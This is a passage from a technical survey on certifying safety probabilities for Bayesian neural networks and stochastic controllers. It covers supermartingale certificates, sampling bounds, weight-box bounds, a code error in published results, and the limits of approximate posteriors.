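Cutting off a normal distribution at 2σ reduces its standard deviation to 88% of the original, at 1.5σ to 74%, and at 0.5σ to 28%. For the linear system, the controller with all layers random has therefore lost most of its uncertainty and behaves much like the network with mean weights. A controller can also draw its weights from the box during training, which lets it explore at random without endangering the system.

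### Supermartingale certificates

Unbounded noise usually rules out an invariant set. A supermartingale certificate gives a probabilistic guarantee instead. Like an invariant set, it covers an unlimited time horizon. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

Žikelić and colleagues assign a number B(x) to every state x. Let p < 1 be the required reach-avoid probability. B is a reach-avoid supermartingale if it is continuous and meets these conditions:

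- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- B(x) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
- B(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- There is an ε > 0 such that, in every state outside the target where B(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x) − ε.

If such a function exists, the system reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least p.

To see why, let λ = 1/(1 − p) and suppose the process stops as soon as it reaches the target or B reaches λ. Every step before that lowers the expected value of B by at least ε. Since B starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε, so the process stops with probability one. The expected value of B when it stops is at most 1. If r is the probability that the process stops because B has reached λ, then λ·r ≤ 1, so r ≤ 1 − p. Since B is at least λ in every unsafe state, the process reaches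 the target without entering an unsafe state with the remaining probability, which is at least p.

The three-state chain from the section on stochastic processes gives a quick check. Start in state 2, with state 1 as the target and state 3 unsafe, and set B = 0, 1 and λ in states 1, 2 and 3. From state 2, the chain stays with probability 0.3 and fails with probability 0.2, so the last condition becomes

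0.3 · 1 + 0.2 · λ ≤ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.1, λ can be 3, which certifies p = 0.667. As ε approaches 0, λ approaches 3.5 and p approaches 0.714, which is the exact probability (0.5 / 0.7).

For larger systems, the algorithm trains a neural network B together with the controller, again alternating with a verifier. The verifier checks the expected decrease only at grid points, chosen so that every state is within a distance τ of one. If c_B, c_f and c_π are Lipschitz constants of B, the dynamics and the controller, then B changes by at most c_B·τ between a state and its grid point, and the expected next value changes by at most c_B·c_f·(c_π + 1)·τ. The verifier therefore requires an extra decrease equal to the sum of these two bounds. It bounds the expected next value by dividing the possible noise into cells and adding up the highest value of B for noise in each cell, weighted by the cell's probability.

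The theorem also applies to a Bayesian network that redraws its weights at every step, because the weights then count as part of the noise. The verification method is harder to extend, because the puck model has 554 weights and biases, and cutting each one's range into just two parts would produce 2^554 cells. If the weights are instead drawn once and kept for the whole run, the same B has to satisfy the conditions for every weight vector in some set. If this set has posterior probability 0.9 and B certifies a probability of 0.95, the guarantee for the run is 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855.

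*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a certificate as any bounded function that never exceeds the reach-avoid probability of a fixed policy, which includes both 1 − B(x)/λ and the cell bounds L_0. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) derives its certificates from the backward recursion and allows them to change from step to step. For continuous time, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the bound 1 − 1/β, where β is the lowest value of the certificate on the unsafe states, so a 95% guarantee needs β = 20.

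A certificate is a sufficient condition for a property, so failing to find one does not show that the property fails. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) lists newer results that use Lévy's 0–1 law to show that a certificate must exist when the property holds.

### When the real system differs from the model

A guarantee about a learned model does not by itself extend to the real system. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for the particular posterior. They argue for Bayesian models because these bring uncertainty into the guarantee. Where data are scarce, the sampled networks make different predictions and the bound falls. This helps only if the posterior is wide enough. In the variational results, an overconfident posterior raises the bound.

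Redrawing the weights at each step weakens the argument further, because a constant error in the model can then look like noise that averages out, as in the boat example. So even with a perfect posterior, the computed bound is not a lower bound on the posterior probability that the real puck reaches its goal safely. A calculation that draws the weights only once would be feasible for a fixed policy and a posterior that consists of a finite list of networks. It needs about as many network evaluations as the calculation with redrawn weights, but it must store a separate set of cell bounds for each network.

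The simulations do not show how well the guarantees carry over to the real environment, because it is unclear where they were run. According to the text, they were run on the Bayesian model, but a figure caption gives the real environment, which is itself a set of equations.

In *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) recognise that most models are imperfect approximations inferred from data, and they model the uncertainty as random disturbances. Independent disturbances at each step can represent wind or sensor noise, but not a wrong value for a vehicle's mass, which causes an error in the same direction every time. Lechner and colleagues assume exact knowledge of the dynamics, so how well their proof applies to the real system depends on the accuracy of the engineer's equations.

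A guarantee for the model can carry over to the real system if we know how far the two differ. Suppose that, for every state and action, the real probability of any set of next states differs from the model's by at most δ. Each stage of the backward recursion then adds an error of at most δ, so the reach-avoid probability over N steps changes by at most N·δ. With δ = 0.01 and 50 steps, a certified probability of 0.789 for the model guarantees only 0.289 for the real system. The value of δ has to come from separate tests or from assumptions about the system, because a posterior does not provide it.

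*VeRecycle* (2025) aims to reclaim guarantees from existing certificates after the system changes. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about checks made while the system is running.

The ε in a supermartingale certificate also leaves some room for error in the model. Suppose the real three-state chain moves from state 2 to the target with probability 0.48 instead of 0.5, and fails with probability 0.22 instead of 0.2. The certificate with λ = 3 remains valid because the expected next value is 0.3 + 0.22 · 3 = 0.96, which is still below 1. Its lower bound of 0.667 is correct, since the true probability is 0.686. A certificate with ε = 0.05 and λ = 3.25 gives a lower bound of 0.692 for the original chain. For the real chain, the expected next value is 1.015, so B no longer decreases in expectation, and 0.692 is higher than the true probability.

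## Estimating the probability and proving bounds on it

When P_safe cannot be calculated exactly, it can be estimated or bounded from below. Drawing networks from the posterior, checking each one and counting the safe ones gives a statistical estimate. Finding regions of weight space in which every network is safe and adding up their probabilities gives a certified lower bound. The estimate works well for networks with many weights but has a small probability of being wrong. The certified bound does not carry this risk, but it is often far too low.

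### Counting safe networks

In their 2019 paper, Cardelli and colleagues run a deterministic verifier on each sampled network and stop once they have enough draws. Each draw is like tossing a coin that shows "safe" with an unknown probability p. If p̂ is the share of safe networks among n independent draws, then

P( |p̂ − p| > θ ) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nθ²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to γ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/γ) / (2θ²), the Chernoff bound. Cardelli and colleagues allow a probability γ of 0.075 that the error exceeds θ = 0.075. Then ln(2/0.075) is 3.283 and 2θ² is 0.01125, so n is 291.9, which rounds up to 292 draws.

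In this formula, raising the confidence takes far fewer extra draws than reducing the error bound θ. With θ = 0.01, about 16,400 draws keep the probability of an error larger than θ below 0.075, and about 107,000 keep it below one in a billion. Dividing θ by ten takes a hundred times as many draws at any confidence level.

Fewer draws are enough when p is close to 0 or 1, because the verdicts then vary less. Massart's inequality makes use of this, but it requires p itself. The algorithm therefore computes a confidence interval [a, b] for p after every draw. The interval may be wrong with probability α = 0.05, which leaves γ − α = 0.025 for the estimate. If b is below ½, the required number of draws is

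n = 2/(9θ²) · ln( 2/(γ − α) ) · (3b + θ) · (3(1 − b) − θ).

For b = 0.1, this gives 170.4, which rounds up to 171 draws. For a = 0.9, a slightly different formula in the paper gives 181. Counting the unsafe networks instead of the safe ones avoids the ten extra draws, because it turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.1. For probabilities between roughly 0.23 and 0.79, the Chernoff number is lower, so the algorithm uses the smaller of the two numbers.

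An interval computed after a fixed number of draws is wrong with probability at most α, but recomputing it after every draw and stopping early when the result is favourable can raise that probability above α. Fixing 292 draws in advance avoids this problem and also allows a sharper conclusion if all 292 networks are safe. In that case, the Chernoff bound shows only that p is at least 0.925, but if p were below 0.991, the probability that all 292 would be safe is less than 0.075.

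### When an attack replaces the verifier

The verifier in these experiments is the reachability method of Ruan and colleagues. It is too slow for whole images, so for larger problems Cardelli and colleagues run gradient-based attacks on each sampled network. A sampled network then counts as safe if the attack fails, so the average converges to the probability that the attack fails. That probability may be well above P_safe, and sampling more networks doesn't reduce this error.

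For example, suppose an attack on the V-shaped network starts at x = 0.2 and always moves uphill. The slope w₁ is nearly always positive, so the attack climbs the right arm and never reaches the left one. It finds a failure in about 16% of draws, although 29% of networks have one, so the estimate settles near 0.84 instead of 0.708.

A fast but incomplete verifier errs in the other direction because it fails to prove some safe networks safe. Running the verifier and the attack on the same sampled networks gives a lower and an upper bound on the share that are safe. For example, if the verifier proves 240 of 300 sampled networks safe and the attack breaks 36, the safe share of the sample is between 0.80 and 0.88. The range for the underlying probability is slightly wider on each side because of sampling error.

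### Digits and traffic signs

The experiments with the verifier used a network with 512 hidden units that distinguishes ones from sevens. Because of the verifier's limits, T varied only the pixels of one small feature in each of two images. In these experiments, the robustness of the dropout network jumped from 1 to 0.

The pattern was similar for attacks on 50 test images of all ten digits. The estimates for dropout, and to a lesser degree for variational inference, were mostly near 0 or 1, while those for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo clustered around the average. Dropout networks were the most robust to weak attacks, but the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network was relatively more robust to strong ones. Each image took about 120 seconds on average.

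The traffic-sign network distinguishes two types of sign and has about 4.3 million weights. It was much less robust than the digit networks under all three methods. The version trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the highest estimated safety in every test, though its accuracy was lower in some.

The almost deterministic behaviour of dropout may be partly due to the dropout rate. Cardelli and colleagues chose the rate that gave the best test accuracy, and another rate would have given a different amount of randomness. The true safety probabilities may also be lower than the estimates from attacks, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

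### Boxes of safe weights

A certified bound requires a proof for many weight vectors at once. P_safe is the probability of the safe weight set H, so the probability of any part of H is a lower bound on it. In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues assemble such a part from boxes:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Put a box around it that extends a chosen number of standard deviations in every coordinate.
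3. Compute bounds on the output for all inputs in T and all weights in the box together.
4. Keep the box if these bounds lie inside S.
5. After many draws, add up the probabilities of the boxes, without counting any overlap twice.

If the weights are independent and normal, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight,

P(box) = Π_j [ Φ((u_j − μ_j)/σ_j) − Φ((l_j − μ_j)/σ_j) ],

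where l_j and u_j are the box's limits for weight j, μ_j and σ_j are that weight's mean and standard deviation, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The third step extends the propagation methods from the opening section, where a layer multiplies fixed weights by uncertain values, to the case where the weights are uncertain too. Interval propagation bounds each product by multiplying the limits of the two intervals in all four combinations and taking the smallest and largest results. If a weight lies in [−1, 2] and a unit's value in [1, 3], the four results are −1, −3, 2 and 6, so the product lies in [−3, 6].

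Linear propagation replaces the product w·z by linear expressions. Since w is at least its lower limit w_L and z at least z_L, the product (w − w_L)(z − z_L) is never negative, and multiplying out gives

w·z ≥ w_L·z + w·z_L − w_L·z_L.

The same argument with w_U − w gives an upper bound. These inequalities are due to McCormick. They preserve information about how the output depends on the inputs and weights, which interval propagation discards after each layer. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers, compared with linear growth for intervals.

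The difference is large for the V-shaped network. Let u₁ and u₂ be the upper limits of the two weights, both positive. Interval propagation bounds max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) separately by 1, so it bounds the output by u₁ + u₂, although no input makes both equal to 1. It can't even prove the network with mean weights safe, because 1 + 1 exceeds the limit of 1.5. Even with arbitrarily many tiny boxes, the total would reach only 0.24. Linear propagation uses max(x, 0) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and max(−x, 0) ≤ (1 − x)/2, which bounds the output by its exact maximum, the larger of u₁ and u₂.

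Even with exact propagation, one box may cover little of H. The largest safe box centred on the mean weights extends one standard deviation each way and has probability 0.683² = 0.466, compared with a P_safe of 0.708.

### The published bounds and an error in the code

One of the applications is an aircraft collision-avoidance network with four inputs, 512 hidden units and nine possible advisories. Wicker and colleagues tested whether it recommends a steep descent, or a steep climb, throughout regions where that is correct, and whether it avoids these advisories where they are wrong. They published these lower bounds:

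| Requirement | Interval propagation | Linear propagation | Boxes sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| always "descend" | 0.9739 (136 s) | 0.9798 (723 s) | 10,500 |
| always "climb" | 0.9701 (117 s) | 0.9867 (628 s) | 9,000 |
| never "descend" | 0.9999 (26 s) | 0.9999 (139 s) | 2,000 |
| never "climb" | 0.9999 (26 s) | 0.9999 (148 s) | 2,000 |

For handwritten digits, the allowed change per pixel was 0.025 for networks with one hidden layer and 0.001 for networks with two. With two layers of 256 units, the reported bound exceeded 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. With two layers of 512 units, it was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

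These values are unreliable because, as Batten and colleagues found, the code published with the paper doesn't compute the formula. It merges the intervals of all boxes separately for each weight and then multiplies the probabilities of the merged intervals. This counts combinations of weights that no verified box contains.

The two-weight network ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁x)) shows the effect. Suppose the input is 1 and outputs up to 1 are safe. The box with w₁ in [0, 2] and w₂ in [0, 0.5] is then safe, as is the box with w₁ in [0, 0.5] and w₂ in [0, 2]. Together they have probability 0.146. The code would merge the intervals to [0, 2] for each weight and return 0.228, although the merged square contains the pair (2, 2), whose output is 4. The result also exceeds 0.198, the total probability of all safe pairs of positive weights.

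According to Batten and colleagues, the published values are large overestimates, and two experts who reviewed the code without being told about the mistake also found it. The method is sound. Batten and colleagues give no corrected values for collision avoidance, so the table is still informative about running times but not about safety.

The perturbation sizes also limit the digit results. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a change of 0.025 is about six steps, but a change of 0.001 is a quarter of one step, so no other image in the usual 8-bit format is within 0.001 of the original.

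### Why many weights make the bound collapse

The loss of probability that weakened the bounds on the averaged prediction also weakens bounds on P_safe. A normal weight stays within four standard deviations of its mean with probability about 0.99994, so a million independent weights all do so with probability about e^−63.

| Half-width of the box | 1,000 weights | 100,000 weights | 1,000,000 weights |
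|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.067 | 10^−117 | 10^−1174 |
| 4σ | 0.94 | 0.0018 | e^−63 |
| 5σ | 0.9994 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 6σ | above 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.998 |

When boxes are too small, enlarging them slightly helps far more than adding more of them. Among boxes of a given size, the one centred on the mean has the highest probability, so with a million weights and half-widths of 4σ, it would take more than 10^27 boxes to bring the total probability near 1. To contain 90% of the probability, a single box needs a half-width of 3.9σ for a thousand weights and 5.3σ for a million.

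Such a box is hard to prove safe because the proof must cover every weight vector in it, including corners unlike anything the posterior is likely to produce. Suppose a unit adds up 512 values, all equal to 1, with independent weights of standard deviation σ. The random errors in the weights mostly cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of √512·σ, or about 23σ. But in a box of half-width 5σ, all 512 weights can be off by 5σ in the same direction, which shifts the sum by 2,560σ. A network that tolerates shifts of up to 200σ would be safe in practically every draw from the posterior, but the box would still contain unsafe weight vectors.

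This explains why the digit networks from 2020 could be certified. Batten and colleagues report that the weights of these networks have standard deviations of about 10^−5. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1, shifting each weight by 5σ changes the input of a hidden unit by at most 0.04. With a standard deviation of 10^−3, the limit would be 3.9. The bounds are best for posteriors so narrow that the network is almost deterministic.

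### Growing the boxes

Wicker and colleagues use the same box size for every draw and every image. Boxes that are too large mostly fail the check, while boxes that are too small contain almost no probability. Batten and colleagues adjust the size automatically. Their first algorithm, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), starts with a small box around a sampled weight vector. PIE enlarges the box step by step in every direction as long as linear propagation proves it safe, then keeps the last box that passed.

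Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE) also takes the shape of H into account. It computes the gradient of the safety margin with respect to the weights, evaluated at the centre of the input region. For each weight, GIE extends the box further in the direction that increases the margin. If the gradient for a weight is zero, for instance because the weight feeds an inactive ReLU unit, GIE extends the box further in both directions.

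For the right half of the V-shaped network, with T = [0, 1] and outputs up to 1.5 allowed, only w₁ matters and P_safe is 0.841. Starting from the mean, PIE finds the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, which has probability 0.683. The gradient shows that lower weights are safer. If GIE therefore extends the interval twice as far downwards as upwards, it finds the interval from 0 to 1.5, which has probability 0.819. When T is the whole of [−1, 1], the gradient doesn't help, because the output at the centre of T is 0 whatever the weights are. GIE then expands equally in all directions and finds the same box as PIE.

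In their comparison, Batten and colleagues corrected the code of the 2020 method, tuned its box size, and gave all three methods the same number of propagation runs per image. The last three columns show the lower bound on P_safe, averaged over test images:

| Hidden layers and units per layer | Weights and biases | Change per pixel | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
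| 1 × 256 | 204,000 | 0.025 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| 1 × 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 256 | 269,000 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 × 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 × 1024 | 1,864,000 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 × 50 (wider posterior) | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2 × 150 (wider posterior) | 142,000 | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |

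The gains are large for networks with one hidden layer and mostly small for networks with two. The largest gain is 32 percentage points, less than the "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract. Most of the improvement comes from growing the boxes rather than from the gradient. The gradient adds at most 3.3% to the running time, however, and it helps a great deal on some images. In one example, it raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%.

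That example comes from a classifier for CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs, where GIE raised the average from 22.0% to 35.6%. Only the classifier's last three layers are Bayesian. The results table lists a perturbation of 0, so the bound applies to the unaltered photographs, where P_safe equals the pointwise safety probability.

The averages also don't show how the bounds are distributed. For the network with one layer of 256 units, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. The average of 51.2% therefore reflects bounds near 100% for about half the images and near 0% for most of the others.

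Batten and colleagues claim to prove that both algorithms always give bounds at least as good as those from fixed boxes around the same sampled weights. This holds for PIE, whose first box is the fixed box, but not for GIE, which starts with a larger one. For the V-shaped network on [−1, 1], a fixed box of one standard deviation around the mean is safe and gives a bound of 0.466. If GIE extends its first box to two standard deviations, that box fails the check and the bound is 0. Small initial boxes make such a failure unlikely in practice.

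### Upper bounds

A lower bound becomes more informative alongside an upper bound. In their 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues obtain one from boxes of unsafe weights. If disjoint boxes K₁, K₂, … contain only weight vectors whose networks fail somewhere in T, then

P_safe ≤ 1 − Σ P(K_i).

To prove that a box of weights is unsafe, it is enough to find one input at which every weight vector in the box gives an output outside S. Showing that the box's computed output bounds extend beyond S is not enough, because the bounds may be too wide. For the V-shaped network, using the input 1 proves that all weights with w₁ above 1.5 are unsafe, which gives an upper bound of 0.841 on the probability of safety. Adding the input −1 lowers the bound to the exact probability, 0.708.

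Both safe and unsafe boxes contain less probability as the dimension grows, so for a large network with a wide Gaussian posterior, the lower bound can be close to 0 and the upper bound close to 1. Li and colleagues use safe and unsafe boxes in the same way for random inputs, but their networks have few inputs. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) also concerns random inputs and leaves larger networks to future work.

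Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again avoids this loss, because the boxes can shrink to single weight vectors. Any remaining gap between the two bounds then comes from vectors for which the verifier's result is inconclusive.

Tighter propagation would also help with Gaussian posteriors, as Batten and colleagues point out. The same calculation is now useful outside Bayesian verification. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies training methods, for example against manipulated data, by computing an interval for every parameter. It therefore needs output bounds that hold for all parameters in these intervals, and it extends the linear method CROWN to obtain them. The main difficulty is with weights whose intervals contain both positive and negative values. An upper bound on w·z requires the upper bound on z if w is positive and the lower bound if w is negative, so neither works for the whole interval.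 If the box extends five standard deviations on each side of the mean, this affects every weight whose mean is within five standard deviations of zero.

Certified bounds for stochastic networks are far behind verification of fixed networks in scale. The 2026 competition for fixed networks included a classifier with 138 million parameters, while Batten and colleagues measured a bound of 0 at fewer than two million parameters.

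### The bound for Gaussian processes

For Gaussian processes, one can avoid weight boxes altogether. The bound from the 2018 paper by Cardelli and colleagues, mentioned earlier in connection with the averaged prediction, comes from the Borell–TIS inequality. Let g be a Gaussian process with mean zero, M its largest value on T, and s² its largest variance at any single input. Then, for every r > 0,

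P( M > E[M] + r ) ≤ e^(−r²/(2s²)).

So the maximum over infinitely many inputs exceeds its average by r about as rarely as a single normal variable with variance s² exceeds its mean by r. The size of T matters only through E[M], which has no simple formula. Cardelli and colleagues bound E[M] with Dudley's entropy integral, which depends on how many small balls it takes to cover T. The distance between two inputs is defined here as the standard deviation of the difference between their outputs.

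The V-shaped network illustrates how accurate the bound is. Its mean output rises by 1 between x = 0 and the ends of T, and the largest random deviation above the mean is 0.34 on average. For the probability that the output rises by more than 3 above its value at 0, r is 3 − 1 − 0.34 = 1.66 and the largest variance is 0.25, so the bound is 0.004. The true probability is 0.00006, so the Borell–TIS step is conservative but useful. However, Dudley's integral gives an upper bound of 6.2 on the 0.34 average, and with that value the theorem gives no bound for rises of less than 7.2.

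Cardelli and colleagues call their bounds tight. They compared the bounds with 10,000 random functions evaluated at 2,025 points around a test input, and found the bounds looser where the variance was higher. They couldn't do this for images of digits because a fine grid would need too many points. Instead, they computed bounds for changes of up to 0.05 or 0.15 per pixel to 14 small patches in three images. For some patches the bound almost doubled with the larger change, while for others it hardly changed. Because these are upper bounds, the differences between them don't prove that the probabilities differ in the same way.

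The method can also be slow, because training takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, and refining the required constants can take time exponential in the number of inputs.

### Which posterior the guarantee covers

All the results for Bayesian networks concern an approximate posterior. The true posterior may give much more probability to unsafe weights, even if the bound is certified for the approximate one.

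How much this objection matters depends on what P_safe is used for. If a manufacturer draws a network from q and installs it, the risk of installing an unsafe network is exactly 1 − P_safe computed under q, whatever the true posterior is. But if P_safe is meant to measure how strongly the data support the claim that a learned model is safe, as in the example of the car on a wet road, then it should be computed under the true posterior, and the objection holds.

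Correcting for the difference is possible in principle but impractical. P_safe under q and under the true posterior differ by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that variational inference usually minimises. But nobody can compute this divergence for these networks, because it depends on an intractable normalising constant. The divergence would also have to be tiny for the bound to be useful. If both distributions treat a million weights as independent and each weight adds only 0.00001 to the divergence, the total is 10 and the bound exceeds 1.

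Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the true posterior better, but its certified bounds are certain only for the list of sampled vectors. Suppose the list contains 292 equally weighted vectors and a verifier proves 263 of them safe. Then P_safe ≥ 0.90 is certain for the list, but for the posterior it is an estimate from 292 samples. The Chernoff bound allows an error of 0.075 for independent samples, and the error here may be larger because successive samples from a Markov chain are not independent.

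### What a low bound means

A lower bound near 0 on P_safe doesn't show that a network is unsafe. P_safe may be low, but the bound can also be near 0 because the boxes contain too little probability or because the propagation is too loose to prove that safe boxes are safe.

Comparing networks by their lower bounds can therefore be misleading. A wide posterior gets a low bound even if nearly all its draws are safe, whereas a narrow posterior gets a high bound if its mean is safe by a sufficient margin. Selecting or training networks for a high certified bound tends to favour those that express little uncertainty, which defeats much of the purpose of a Bayesian network.

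Sampling can settle many of these cases. Batten and colleagues drew 50 networks per image and checked each with interval propagation. For most of the stochastic networks they tested, the share of draws proved safe was still higher than the certified bound. With 50 draws, the error for a single image can be as large as 0.19 at 95% confidence. Interval propagation can fail to prove that a safe network is safe, but it never accepts an unsafe one, so apart from this sampling error, the true probabilities are at least as high as the measured shares.

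Wicker and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that statistical bounds may not be sufficient for safety-critical systems, which need guarantees without a probability of error. This objection is weaker than it seems, because lowering the sampling error probability from 0.075 to one in a billion takes only 6.5 times as many draws. Sampling still takes a lot of computation when the failure probability is very small. Showing that P_safe is at least 0.999999 with 95% confidence takes about three million safe draws, each with its own proof. A single proof could show this if it covered a box containing nearly all of the posterior, but so far such proofs exist mainly for small networks or very narrow posteriors.
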